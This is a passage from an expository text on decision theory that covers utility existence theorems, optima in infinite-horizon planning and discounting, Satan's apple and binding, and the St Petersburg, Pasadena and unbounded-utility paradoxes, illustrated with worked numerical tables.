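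The economist Gérard Debreu found a condition that prevents this. Preferences are continuous if, whenever x ≻ y, every option close enough to x is also preferred to every option close enough to y. In Rubinstein's version of Debreu's theorem, the options are lists of n numbers and their set is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two members. Complete, transitive and continuous preferences over such a set have a continuous utility function. The lexicographic ranking is not continuous, because (1, 1) is better than (1, 0), but lowering the first number of (1, 1) even slightly, say to 0.999, makes it worse than (1, 0).

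Rubinstein's proof starts from a countable list of options that comes arbitrarily close to every option. Each listed option in turn gets a number between those of the already numbered options ranked just above and below it. Every option except those at the very top or bottom of the ranking then gets the supremum of the numbers given to listed options ranked below it. When x ≻ y, continuity ensures that some listed option lies between them, so x and y get different numbers.

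Continuity is sufficient for a utility function but not necessary, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Theory of Choice* points out. The van driver's preferences jump at the edge of the quay, yet the function in the table still represents them. A utility function does require a countable list of options such that, whenever x ≻ y, some option on the list ranks between them or ties with one of them. On the unit square, only an option whose first number is a can separate (a, 1) from (a, 0), so the list would need an entry for every a and could not be countable.

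Debreu's theorem does not mention compactness and does not promise an optimum. All four combinations occur.

| | Utility function | No utility function |
|---|---|---|
| Best option | Choosing among cities ranked Cardiff, Bangkok, Amsterdam | Lexicographic preferences on the unit square |
| No best option | The number-choosing game | Lexicographic preferences on the unit square without the options where a₁ = 1 |

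Lexicographic preferences have a best option on any nonempty compact set. It has the largest a₁ in the set and, among the options with that a₁, the largest a₂. The extreme value theorem guarantees that both maxima exist. Quartieri's general theorem also covers these preferences, even though they fail Bergstrom and Walker's openness condition. Failing to find a utility function is therefore no evidence that a problem lacks an optimum. Dean notes that a utility function and an optimum both exist if the preferences are continuous and the choice set is compact.

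### Enlarging a truncated problem

It can be hard to tell whether a complicated problem satisfies any of these conditions. A practical test is to solve the problem on a compact part of the choice set, then enlarge that part and solve again. If the solution settles away from the artificial boundary, the problem probably has an optimum. If it keeps moving to the boundary, something is probably wrong.

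Suppose x can be any number from zero upwards, and compare the utility functions 10√x − x and x/(1 + x).

| Largest x allowed | Best x for 10√x − x | Its utility | Best x for x/(1 + x) | Its utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 21.6 | 10 | 0.909 |
| 20 | 20 | 24.7 | 20 | 0.952 |
| 40 | 25 | 25 | 40 | 0.976 |
| 80 | 25 | 25 | 80 | 0.988 |

The first solution settles at 25. The second doubles every time the limit doubles, but its utility seems to settle near 1, so checking only the utilities would miss the problem.

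When the choice set lacks an edge, the truncation should stop just inside it, for example at 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 for the numbers below 1. In *Fixed point theory*, Border treats both cases together as unions of a growing sequence of compact sets. He calls a sequence of options escaping if it eventually leaves each of those compact sets for good.

A solution that has settled may still not be the optimum, because a better option can lie beyond the largest truncation. No finite number of trials can rule this out. For example, if the first function included a rebate of 2 for every unit of x above 1,000, someone who repeatedly doubled the limit from 10 to 1,280 would get the answer 25 six times in a row. At 2,560 the best x would jump to the limit, and it would then rise with every larger limit, because the rebate outweighs the cost of each further unit.

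The best option in a truncated choice set is best overall if every option outside the truncation is worse than some option inside it. For example, if utility is 10√x − x without the rebate, every x above 100 gives negative utility, while x = 0 gives 0. The best option between 0 and 100 is therefore the best of all. Border proves a more general version for convex choice sets. Suppose the choice set has a compact part D such that, for every option outside D, some option in D is preferred to it. If the set L(x) of options to which x is preferred is open for every x, and no option is a mixture of options preferred to it, then D contains a maximal option.

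A solution at the boundary also does not prove that there is no optimum. With limits of 10 and 20, the first function behaves like the second. To show that x/(1 + x) has no maximum, one has to prove that its value is always higher at x + 1 than at x, and a table cannot show this for every x.

The solutions can also converge on the wrong option. If the van driver can go no further than 0.9, then 0.99, then 0.999, the best position is always the furthest one allowed. These positions approach 1, which the original problem permits but which puts the van in the water.

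Gaps in the preferences create the same danger, and *A Maximum Theorem for Incomplete Preferences* (2020) gives extra conditions under which a limit of maximal options is itself maximal. Suppose the tenant's list contains flat F, with 5 for space and 8 for location, flat G, with 5 for each, and an endless series of flats that score 5 + 1/n for space and 5 − 1/n for location. She compares F and G with the first ten flats in the series, then with the first hundred, and so on. The last flat she adds is maximal each time, because it has more space than F and G and a better location than the earlier flats in the series. The series approaches G, which is not maximal because F has the same space and a better location.

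## Plans over an unlimited future

A trustee must choose when to spend $1 million on charity. The fund grows by 5% a year while she waits, but a crash or a fraud could wipe it out. If she can always wait another year, her choice set has no last date. Whether it has a best date depends on how the growth compares with the risk.

### When to spend an endowment

Suppose growth and risk act continuously, the good she does is proportional to what she spends, and it counts the same whenever it happens. A fund that survives for t years grows by a factor of e^(0.05t). At a yearly loss rate of λ, it survives that long with probability e^(−λt). In millions of dollars, a plan to spend it in year t has an expected value of

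V(t) = e^(0.05t) · e^(−λt) = e^((0.05 − λ)t).

| Loss rate | Expected value | Best date |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | e^(0.02t) | None, because every later date is better |
| 5% | 1 | Every date ties |
| 6% | e^(−0.01t) | Now |

If the options are only dates, the optimum is trivial at a loss rate of 5%, because every date is equally good. If "never spend" is also an option, the trustee can rule it out because it is worth nothing.

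At 3%, the plans with the highest expected values are also the ones most likely to fail.

| Planned date | Fund if it survives | Chance that it survives | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $1 million | 100% | $1 million |
| Year 50 | $12.2 million | 22% | $2.7 million |
| Year 100 | $148 million | 5% | $7.4 million |
| Year 200 | $22 billion | 0.25% | $54.6 million |

A trustee who plans to spend in year 200 has a 1 in 400 chance of having anything to spend, and year 201 is better still by the same calculation. Landesman (1995), in *When to Terminate a Charitable Trust?*, describes such cases as a frustrating dilemma for altruistic maximizers, whose options improve without end. Dorf on Law's *When Does Charity Do the Most Good?* (2016) raises the choice between spending and waiting as a practical question, because some major charities appear to be hoarding money while the need for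 it grows.

In *The philanthropist's paradox*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a donor tells his executors to keep investing until the money will do as much good as possible. No date satisfies this instruction, so they never spend anything and the fund does no good. As in the number-choosing game, having a reason to prefer each later date does not give them a reason to wait forever.

Economists sometimes use this problem to argue that people should give less weight to the future, since otherwise they would save nearly everything and never enjoy it. Rendall (2018), in *Discounting and the Paradox of the Indefinitely Postponed Splurge*, denies that giving the present and the future equal weight could make people save forever. He thinks the real difficulty is that nobody can foresee the end of the world.

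Foresight matters in the trustee's case. If she knew that the world would end just after year 300, she should spend the money in year 300. If the world instead has a constant 3% chance of ending each year, and the fund faces no other danger, her calculation is the same as before, and she still has no best date even though the world is certain to end eventually.

An optimum can also appear if the benefits of waiting shrink. Suppose the value of spending rises by the same amount each year, from 1 now to 1 + t in year t, and the loss rate is 2%. The expected value is

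V(t) = (1 + t) · e^(−0.02t).

In year t the value grows at a rate of 1/(1 + t), which is 10% in year 9 and 1% in year 99. The trustee should wait as long as this rate exceeds the loss rate of 2%. The two rates are equal in year 49, when the expected value is 50 · e^(−0.98), or about 18.8. With constant growth of 5% and a constant risk of 3%, waiting another year is always better, so there is no date at which she should stop.

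### Sharing a cake with everyone who will ever live

The trustee spends everything on one date, but a plan can also spread a resource over many periods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) attributes the following problem to the mathematician David Gale. A cake that never spoils has to feed infinitely many generations.

Suppose the cake has size 1, a share of size c gives a generation utility √c, and all generations count equally. An extra slice adds less utility for a generation with a large share than for one with a small share, so evening out two unequal shares raises their combined utility. If there are only N generations, equal shares of 1/N are best, and total utility is N · √(1/N) = √N. Total utility is therefore 2 for four generations, 10 for a hundred, and 100 for ten thousand.

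With no last generation there is no best plan:

1. If any two shares in a plan are unequal, evening them out makes those two generations better off in total and leaves the others as they were. So the plan is not best.
2. If all the shares are equal, they must all be zero, because any positive share would use up the cake after finitely many generations.
3. Zero for everyone is the worst plan of all.

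The improvement in line 1 doesn't change total utility if that total is infinite. In one such plan, generation t gets 1/(t(t + 1)), so the shares are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on, which add up to 1. The generations' utilities, which are the square roots of their shares, are larger than 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on. The sum of those fractions grows without limit, so total utility is infinite. If the first two generations get 1/3 each instead, their combined utility rises from 1.115 to 1.155, but the total is still infinite.

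Whether a plan's total utility is infinite also depends on where the utility scale places zero. Adding 1 to every generation's utility doesn't change how two plans compare over a hundred generations, since each total rises by 100. Over infinitely many generations, the same change gives every plan, including the plan in which nobody eats, an infinite total.

Discounting gives later utilities less weight. With a discount factor of 0.9, each generation's utility counts for 90% of what the previous generation's counts for, and the planner maximizes

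√c₀ + 0.9√c₁ + 0.81√c₂ + …

Moving a crumb from one generation to another cannot raise total discounted utility in the best plan. The weighted value of an extra crumb, 0.9ᵗ/(2√cₜ), must therefore be the same for every t, so each share is 0.9² = 0.81 times the one before. For the shares to add up to 1, the first must be 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. Total discounted utility is then √0.19/0.19, or about 2.29.

| Discount factor | First share | Total discounted utility |
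|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 2.29 |
| 0.99 | 0.0199 | 7.09 |
| 0.999 | 0.0020 | 22.4 |
| 1 (no discounting) | No best plan | No best plan |

As the discount factor approaches 1, every share in the best plan shrinks towards zero, so the best plans approach the plan of never eating, which is the worst. Discounting makes utility continuous on a compact set of plans. Without it, utility is not continuous, because plans with smaller and smaller equal shares approach the plan of never eating while their total utility keeps rising.

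### Discounted sums, averages and overtaking

The cake problem shows that a planner comparing endless streams of utility needs a better criterion than the plain sum. Let x₁, x₂, x₃, … be the utilities in successive periods. Theorists commonly use one of the following criteria.

- The discounted sum is x₁ + βx₂ + β²x₃ + …, where the discount factor β is between 0 and 1. It is also a common objective in reinforcement learning.
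- The long-run average is the limit of (x₁ + … + xₙ)/n as n grows.
- The overtaking criterion counts one stream as at least as good as another if, from some period on, its running total is never lower. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the idea to work by Tjalling Koopmans and Carl Christian von Weizsäcker in 1965.

| First stream | Second stream | Discounted sum, β = 0.9 | Long-run average | Overtaking |
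|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 every period | 2 every period | Second (10 against 20) | Second (1 against 2) | Second |
| 0 for a million periods, then 2 | 2 every period | Second (almost 0 against 20) | Tie (2 each) | Second |
| 0 for a million periods, then 2 | 1 every period | Second (almost 0 against 10) | First (2 against 1) | First |
| 1, 4, 0, 4, 0, 4, … | 2 every period | Second (19.95 against 20) | Tie (2 each) | Undecided |
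| 2 for one period, 0 for 10, 2 for 100, 0 for 1,000, … | 1 every period | Second (8.28 against 10) | Undecided | Undecided |

All the criteria agree on the first row, where the undiscounted sums are both infinite.

The second row shows the main weakness of the long-run average. Wasting a million periods doesn't change it, because any finite number of periods is a negligible share of an infinite future. In the cake problem, no plan can yield a total of more than √N over the first N generations, so the average over those generations is at most 1/√N, which tends to zero. Every plan therefore has a long-run average of zero, so every plan is optimal, including the one in which nobody eats.

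In the third row, the discounted sum is lower for the stream that is twice as good as the other in every period after the first million. The overtaking criterion ranks that stream higher because its running total catches up by period 2,000,000 and is ahead in every later period.

Overtaking does not rank the streams in the fourth row because neither running total stays ahead. The totals are 1, 5, 5, 9, 9 for the first stream and 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 for the second, so the first is behind by 1, then ahead by 1, and so on forever. In the last row, even the average does not converge. It is 1.82 after 111 periods and 0.18 after 1,111, and it keeps rising and falling as the blocks get longer.

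A planner who uses overtaking therefore has incomplete preferences over streams. She can also lack a best option even when she can compare every plan. Suppose the trustee, still facing a 3% loss rate, spends a fixed fraction of the fund each year instead of all of it at once. If she spends 1% a year, the expected total she has given after t years is e^(0.01t) − 1. At 0.5% a year it is (e^(0.015t) − 1)/3, which is smaller at first but larger after about 201 years. No rate is best, because any positive rate is eventually overtaken by every lower positive rate, and a rate of zero gives nothing.

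The discounted sum can fail too. If utility grows by 12% a period and β = 0.9, each term is 0.9 · 1.12 = 1.008 times the one before, and the sum is infinite. A stream with twice the utility in every period also has an infinite sum, so the criterion cannot rank the two.

One way to look for an overtaking optimum is to solve the problem for a finite number of periods and then let that number grow. Cai and Nitta prove in *Treating the Future Equally* that, under two conditions, the limit of the finite solutions is an overtaking optimum for the endless problem. Some such conditions are necessary, because the finite solutions to the cake problem converge to giving everyone nothing.

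### Ramsey's objection to discounting

Ramsey asked in 1928 how much of its output a nation should save. Discounting future utility would have made the question easier, but he called it "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to a weak imagination. With a discount factor of 0.9, a million units of utility 200 periods from now count for less than a thousandth of a unit today.

Ramsey instead assumed that utility has an upper bound, which he called Bliss, and added up how far each period falls short of it. Suppose Bliss is 10. One plan falls short by 4, then 2, then 1, and another by 6, then 3, then 1.5, with both shortfalls continuing to halve each period. Both plans have infinite total utility, but their total shortfalls are 8 and 12, so the first is better. The method works only if the shortfalls shrink quickly enough to have a finite sum. It fails for the cake, because the shares must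 shrink towards zero, which moves utility away from Bliss.

Giving all generations equal weight can demand a great deal of the present one. Because investment is productive, each unit saved now yields more than a unit later. In a simple economy that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, the best fraction of output to save is

s = (μ − δ)/(σμ),

where μ is the return on investment, δ is the discount rate, and σ measures how quickly an extra unit of consumption loses value as people get richer. The entry sets μ at 5% and takes the other values from economists who have written on climate change.

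| Values from | σ | δ | Fraction saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| William Nordhaus (1994) | 1 | 3% | 40% |
| William Cline (1992) | 1.5 | 0 | 67% |
| Nicholas Stern (2007) | 1 | 0.1% | 98% |

With σ = 1, the fraction saved approaches 100% as the discount rate falls to zero. Saving everything would mean consuming nothing, so there is no optimum at a zero rate, as with the cake. With Cline's values, the discount rate is zero but an optimum still exists because σ is higher. Whether a planner who follows Ramsey in not discounting has a best plan therefore depends on the utility function and the economy. Koopmans thought it unwise to choose a discount rate before checking what it implies in such models.

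Koopmans and Peter Diamond also found that equal treatment conflicts with two requirements that look weak. A function V that assigns a number to every endless stream must discount if it is monotonic and continuous. V is monotonic if it gives a higher number whenever some generation gains and none loses, and continuous if similar streams get similar numbers.

The long-run average treats generations equally, but it is not monotonic, since a loss to a million generations does not change it. Overtaking never ranks a stream lower because one generation gains, but it does not assign numbers to streams. A planner who rejects discounting must therefore give up equal treatment, monotonicity or a numerical objective.

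The risk of extinction is a less controversial reason for discounting. If there is a 10% chance in each period that nobody will be alive in the next, a planner who weights each generation by its chance of existing uses a discount factor of 0.9. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick allowed for this risk while insisting that the date of a person's happiness makes no difference to its value. The trustee's loss rate worked in the same way. A planner who discounts for this reason has to match the discount factor to the actual risk and may not lower it just to obtain an optimum.

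### Satan's apple

So far the planner has chosen a whole plan at the start. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004) argue that when someone faces infinitely many decisions, it can matter enormously whether they make them all at once or one at a time.

In the paper's main example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take whichever she likes. She has to leave the Garden of Eden if she takes infinitely many pieces, but nothing bad happens if she takes only finitely many. Either way, she can eat the pieces she took.

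In the version of the problem in *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010), the first piece is half the apple and has utility 1/2, the second is a quarter and has utility 1/4, and so on. Expulsion lowers utility by 10.

| Pieces Eve takes | Utility |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| The first three | 0.875 |
| The first ten | 0.999 |
| All the odd-numbered pieces | −9.33 |
| All of them | −9 |

Satan tells Eve to consider the first piece alone. If she takes finitely many of the others, she can add this one without leaving the Garden. If she takes infinitely many of the others, she has to leave anyway, so she may as well eat this one too. Either way, taking the first piece gains her 1/2. Similar reasoning applies to every other piece, so she takes them all and ends up 9 units worse off than if she had refused the whole apple.

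If Eve chooses her whole selection at once, Satan's argument is invalid. Arntzenius and colleagues explain its appeal by comparing it with choosing an outfit. Suppose someone's green trousers improve any outfit she could wear. She has finitely many outfits, so some outfit is best. It must include the green trousers, because otherwise putting them on would improve it. So she should wear them.

The second step of that argument works only if there is a best outfit. Eve has no best selection, because she can improve any finite selection by adding a piece, and every infinite selection is worse than taking nothing. She cannot improve "take everything" by adding a piece, but it is still worse than taking nothing.

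The argument is harder to answer if Satan offers the pieces one at a time. In Meacham's version, Satan offers the first piece after a minute, the second 30 seconds later, the third 15 seconds after that, and so on, halving the wait each time, so all the offers are over within two minutes. Whether Eve should take a piece then depends on how she expects that choice to affect her later ones. If taking the first piece would lead her to take all the rest, and refusing it would lead her to refuse them all, she should refuse it.

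Suppose instead that she knows her present choice has no influence on her later ones. Then she can treat those choices as fixed, and taking the present piece is better whatever they are. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that she is rationally required to take every piece, even though she can foresee the result.

They try to make this easier to accept by giving Eve's decisions to infinitely many advisers, each in a separate cubicle and responsible for one piece. Adviser 37 wants only what is best for Eve and knows that his decision will not affect anyone else's, so he should recommend taking piece 37. The others should recommend taking theirs.

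The advisers might think alike, in which case a refusal by adviser 37 would be evidence that the others will refuse too. Under evidential decision theory, that evidence is a reason for adviser 37 to refuse. Arntzenius and colleagues do not treat it as a reason, because they accept causal decision theory, under which only an act's effects matter.

### Binding oneself

Eve would avoid expulsion if she could bind herself at the start to take only the first million pieces. A plan she could still change would not help, since after a million pieces she would have the same reason to take one more. Binding herself gives her the same problem as deciding about all the pieces at once, so there is still no best number to commit to.

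The commitment has to be extremely reliable. Jamie Dreier pointed out to Arntzenius and colleagues that even a one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece is too high if the chances are independent and stay the same forever, because over infinitely many offers Eve would be certain to take infinitely many pieces.

People usually want to bind themselves because they expect their values to change. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he knew the Sirens' song would change what he wanted. *The philanthropist's paradox* gives the example of a donor who cares only about people alive at the moment he chooses. In 2017 he wants to invest for 50 years and then help those who were alive in 2017. By 2067 he also cares about people born since, so he wants to invest for another 50 years. Binding himself in 2017 would solve his original problem, but he would resent it in 2067.

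Eve benefits from binding herself even though her values never change and she always prefers to stay in the Garden. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that an Eve who cannot bind herself may end up badly off without being irrational. On their view, rationality applies to individual choices, and there is no further standard for the whole sequence.

Meacham draws from their discussion what he calls the Binding Principle: a counterintuitive result does not count against a theory of choice if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves.

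He says binding could mean either an extra option that takes the agent straight to the outcome of a plan or the willpower to carry the plan out. Only the extra option helps an agent who always follows standard decision theory. When the time comes to refuse the next piece, the theory requires her to take it, so using willpower to refuse would violate the theory.

Without restrictions, the principle excuses some plainly bad rules. One is the rule that people should maximize expected utility if they can bind themselves and minimize it if they cannot. Its advice is bad only for people who cannot bind themselves, so the principle excuses it. Meacham therefore restricts the principle to rules whose advice depends only on the agent's current beliefs, utilities and options.

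He argues that even the restricted principle should be abandoned. If accepted, the principle would affect several other disputes, including the one over Newcomb's problem. An agent may take either one closed box or both that box and a second one containing $1,000. A very accurate predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, since the money is already in place, but its followers usually leave with $1,000 while others leave with $1 million. An agent who could bind herself before the prediction would commit to taking one box, so under the principle, the smaller winnings would not be an objection to causal decision theory.

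Meacham thinks the principle fails for similar reasons to an earlier one about mixed acts, in which an agent lets a random device choose for her. A more direct objection is that a theory of choice is supposed to advise people with the abilities they have. If Eve cannot bind herself, she still has to decide whether to take the first piece. The fact that binding would help her explains how she got into trouble, but it does not show that taking every piece was good advice.

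Meacham lists theories by the philosophers Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen as alternatives that avoid these consequences. Defenders of standard theory can reply that an agent who sticks to a plan must refuse a piece she wants and could have without further loss.

### Discontinuity at infinity

Barrett and Arntzenius describe another series of good choices with a bad result in *An Infinite Decision Puzzle*. An agent faces an endless stack of dollar bills numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. At step n she may either take one bill, or take 2ⁿ⁺¹ bills and then hand back the lowest-numbered bill she holds, which is destroyed at once.

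The second choice gains her $3 at the first step, $7 at the second and $15 at the third. But if she always makes it, she hands back bill 1 at step 1, bill 2 at step 2, and so on. If each step takes half as long as the last, she can complete infinitely many steps, and she then has no bills left. She would have infinitely many if she had taken a single bill each time.

Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, call this pattern discontinuity at infinity. A sequence of choices, each apparently justified, converges to a limit choice whose utility is much lower than the limit of the utilities along the way.

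| Problem | Utility after n steps | Limit of these utilities | Utility of the limit choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting n years with a 3% loss rate | e^(0.02n) | None that is finite | 0 (never spending) |
| Dividing the cake into n equal shares | √n | None that is finite | 0 (never eating) |
| Taking the first n pieces of apple | 1 − 1/2ⁿ | 1 | −9 (taking them all) |
| Taking the larger number of bills n times | 2ⁿ⁺² − 4 − n | None that is finite | 0 (no bills left) |

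In each case the limit choice is worse than stopping after the first step, although someone who sees only the third column might expect it to be excellent.

Bartha and colleagues compare Eve with an agent whose preferences form a loop. Suppose after Eve has taken every piece, someone offers to cancel all her choices for a fee of 1. She accepts, because −1 is better than −9. Satan then makes his offers again, and she takes every piece and pays another fee. She is a money pump, although her preferences among the outcomes are complete and transitive.

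This is awkward for anyone who uses money pumps to show that cyclic preferences are irrational. Bartha and colleagues examine solutions based on binding and on deliberative dynamics, which models how an agent's intentions shift while she deliberates. They conclude that if these solutions fail, money-pump arguments are invalid.

Gustafsson's defence of every axiom of expected utility theory relies on such arguments. His case against the tenant who traded down to a worse flat assumed that an irrational sequence of choices must contain an irrational choice, unless her preferences were at fault. Arntzenius and colleagues can accept this assumption because they deny that Eve's sequence is irrational. But a defender of the tenant could also deny that her sequence is irrational.

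The best reply is probably that the cases differ in length. Three swaps are enough to exploit an agent with cyclic preferences, and four offers were enough for the graduate. Satan needs infinitely many offers, because Eve does well if they stop at any finite number. Someone could therefore hold that money pumps reveal a mistake only when they are finite. Arntzenius and colleagues similarly think that arguments from Dutch books, which are sets of individually attractive bets that together guarantee a loss, have no force in infinite cases.

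In a realistic problem, the penalty would probably arise before the infinite limit. Suppose each piece Eve takes carries an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of expulsion. The sixth piece adds about 0.016 to her utility, and the added risk subtracts about 0.01, so the piece is worth taking. The seventh adds only 0.008 for about the same risk. If she chooses her whole selection at once, she does best to choose the first six pieces.

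## Risky options with infinite or undefined expected utility

The trustee and Eve each had infinitely many options. Someone with only two options can have a similar problem if one of them is a gamble with infinitely many possible results. Even if she can rank every result, the expected utility formula may not determine whether she should take the gamble.

### The St Petersburg gamble

A dealer tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first head comes on toss n, the player receives 2ⁿ. Nicolas Bernoulli described a game of this kind in a 1713 letter.

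| First head on toss | Chance | Prize | Chance × prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8 | 1 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 1,024 | 1 |

Every possible toss adds 1 to the expectation, so the expectation is infinite. Yet the player wins 4 or less three times out of four. If the prizes are dollars, someone who maximizes expected money should give up everything she owns for one game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* says this looks like a counterexample to the principle of maximizing expected value, though it isn't strictly a contradiction.

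The usual reply is that extra money matters less to people as they get richer. If the utility of x dollars is log₂ x, the prize on toss n has utility n. The expected utility is then 1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + … = 2, so the gamble is worth only $4. But the expected utility is infinite again if the prizes are $4, $16, $256 and so on, each the square of the last, because their utilities are 2, 4, 8 and so on. Such a game exists for any utility function with no upper bound, so from here on prizes are stated in utility.

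The Petrograd game, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Mark Colyvan, adds 1 to every prize in the St. Petersburg game. The player does better however the coin lands, but both games have an infinite expectation, so the formula ranks them as equal. The formula also gives an infinite value to a one in a thousand chance of playing either game, and to playing either game for an entry fee of a million.

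The gamble cannot simply have the value "infinity" either. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, show this with a character called Lin. She values each extra dollar equally, however rich she is, and ranks gambles with finitely many possible results by their expected value. She also prefers one option to another if it is sure to be at least as good and might be better.

1. Suppose a ticket pays the St Petersburg prize if a head comes within n tosses and nothing otherwise. Its expected value is n dollars. The full gamble is at least as good and might pay more, so it is worth more than n dollars to Lin. This holds for every n.
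2. The full gamble is nevertheless sure to pay a finite sum. If Lin had something worth more than every finite sum, perhaps true love, she would certainly lose by swapping it for the gamble.
3. So the gamble is better than every finite sum and worse than anything better than every finite sum. Nothing can be exactly as good as it.

Lin can compare the gamble with any prize, but no utility a prize could have, finite or infinite, correctly represents the gamble's value.

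### Ties at infinity

A single prize of infinite value causes a simpler problem. Blaise Pascal argued that people should wager on God's existence by trying to live as believers, because eternal life with God would be infinitely good. If the probability that God exists is p > 0, wagering has expected utility p · ∞ = ∞, which outweighs any finite loss.

The philosopher Alan Hájek objected in 2003 that other ways of behaving have the same expected utility. Suppose the chance that God exists is 0.1.

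| Act | Chance of eternal life | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | 0.1 | ∞ |
| Toss a coin and wager for God if it lands heads | 0.05 | ∞ |
| Wager for God if a one-in-a-million lottery ticket wins | 0.0000001 | ∞ |
| Refuse, with a one-in-a-billion chance of a later conversion | 0.0000000001 | ∞ |

The formula excludes only acts with no chance of eternal life, and almost any act leaves some chance of a later conversion. So nearly everything she could do is optimal, including refusing the wager, which makes the optimum trivial. If some acts also carry a chance of infinite punishment, their expected utility is ∞ − ∞, which is undefined.

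The same tie can arise without an infinite prize. In the LessWrong post *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, Christiano (2022) suggests that anyone who thinks utilities could be unbounded should give positive probability to meeting a St Petersburg gamble. If that chance remains whatever they do, all their options have infinite expected utility, even when they are choosing what to have for breakfast.

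### The Pasadena game

Nover and Hájek (2004), in *Vexing expectations*, change the St Petersburg game so that the player sometimes loses. If the first head comes on toss n, the payoff is (−1)ⁿ⁻¹ · 2ⁿ/n. She wins 2 on the first toss, loses 2 on the second, wins 2.67 on the third, loses 4 on the fourth, and so on. Multiplying each payoff by its chance gives the series

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − …

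In this order the sum is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, so the game looks worth playing. But the sum depends on the order. The Players' Tribune's *The Wednesday Morning Math Challenge* asks for the sum of the same terms with two negative terms after each positive one:

1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + …

Adding the positive term and the first negative term in each group gives 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/8 + …, which is half the original series, so the sum is now about 0.35.

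Any other total is possible too, because the positive terms alone add up to infinity and the negative terms to minus infinity. To get 2, we add positive terms until the total passes 2. The first eight, from 1 to 1/15, give 2.02. Subtracting 1/2 gives 1.52, and the next thirteen positive terms raise the total to 2.004. We then subtract 1/4 and continue. Because the terms shrink towards zero, the total converges to 2. The same method works for −50 or any other number.

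Someone deciding whether to play therefore gets different recommendations depending on how the payoffs are written out, even though the game is the same. Strictly speaking, the game has no expected utility, so it has no place in a ranking by expected utility. This differs from the problem with infinite expectations, which make too many options tie.

A natural reply is to add the terms in the order of the tosses, but Nover and Hájek deny that any order is privileged. *Putting Expectations in Order* (2007) defends decision theory's sensitivity to order, but presents the Alternating St Petersburg Game as a case in which fixing the order does not help. If the payoffs are 2, −4, 8, −16 and so on, the series is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, which does not converge because its running total alternates between 1 and 0.

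The standard axioms do not fix a value for the Pasadena game either. In *Complex Expectations*, Hájek and Nover (2008) report a proof by Terrence Fine that any finite values for the St Petersburg, Pasadena and Altadena games are consistent with those axioms. The Altadena game pays 1 more than the Pasadena game no matter which toss gives the first head. Someone can therefore satisfy the axioms and still prefer the Pasadena game, although she would certainly do better in the Altadena game. *Perplexing expectations* suggests that further axioms might settle the question.

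### Christiano's contradictions

These games might only show that the expected utility formula needs an extension to infinite cases. Christiano's post argues that no extension can do everything people want from it. He starts from preferences among gambles and does not assume that a utility function exists. Nor does his first result require the preferences to be complete or transitive. It has three premises:

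- Antisymmetry: nobody prefers A to B and also B to A.
- Unbounded utilities: there is an endless series of outcomes X₁, X₂, X₃, …, each more than twice as good as the last when measured from a baseline X₀. In symbols, Xₙ ≺ ½X₀ + ½Xₙ₊₁, where the right-hand side is an even chance of X₀ or Xₙ₊₁. An even chance of X₀ or X₁ is also better than X₀ for certain.
- Dominance: if someone replaces every prize in a lottery with something she prefers, she prefers the new lottery. This applies even if there are infinitely many prizes.

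For example, suppose a woman would swap one extra year of life for an even chance of three, three for an even chance of nine, and so on without end.

1. Let L be the lottery that gives X₀ with probability 1/2, X₁ with probability 1/4, X₂ with probability 1/8, and so on.
2. Replace X₀ with an even chance of X₀ or X₁, replace X₁ with an even chance of X₀ or X₂, and so on. She prefers each replacement, so by Dominance she prefers the new lottery to L.
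3. In the new lottery, the chance of X₀ is 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2. The chance of X₁ is half of 1/2, the chance of X₂ is half of 1/4, and so on. These are the same chances as in L.
4. The new lottery is therefore L itself. She prefers L to L, which Antisymmetry forbids.

Christiano notes that the outcomes need not double in value. The same contradiction follows if each is at least 0.00001% better than the last.

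His second result covers people who think that outcomes can be both arbitrarily good and arbitrarily bad. It needs only a weaker form of Dominance, on which a mixture is better than some fixed outcome if every part of it is better, and worse if every part is worse. Suppose a lottery pays 1, −3, 9, −27, 81 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the fixed outcome is worth 0. We can divide the lottery into parts in two ways.

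| Division | Average payoff within each part |
|---|---|
| (1 and −3), (9 and −27), … | −1/3, −3, … |
| 1 alone, (−3 and 9), (−27 and 81), … | 1, 1, 9, … |

Within each pair, the first payoff is twice as likely as the second. Every part in the first row is worse than 0 and every part in the second row is better than 0, so the lottery is both worse and better than 0.

Christiano then replaces dominance with the principle that someone who is indifferent between X₀ and each of several lotteries should also be indifferent between X₀ and any mixture of them. Halving the stakes of the alternating game gives a lottery with the same probabilities and payoffs of 1, −2, 4, −8 and so on. If we pair the payoffs in order, starting with the first, each pair averages exactly 0, so the whole lottery is as good as 0. But if we leave the first payoff alone and pair the rest, the lottery is an even chance of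 1 or something as good as 0, which ought to be better than 0. This version also assumes transitivity, and that a mixture of a better and a worse gamble ranks between them.

### Lin's wasted trip

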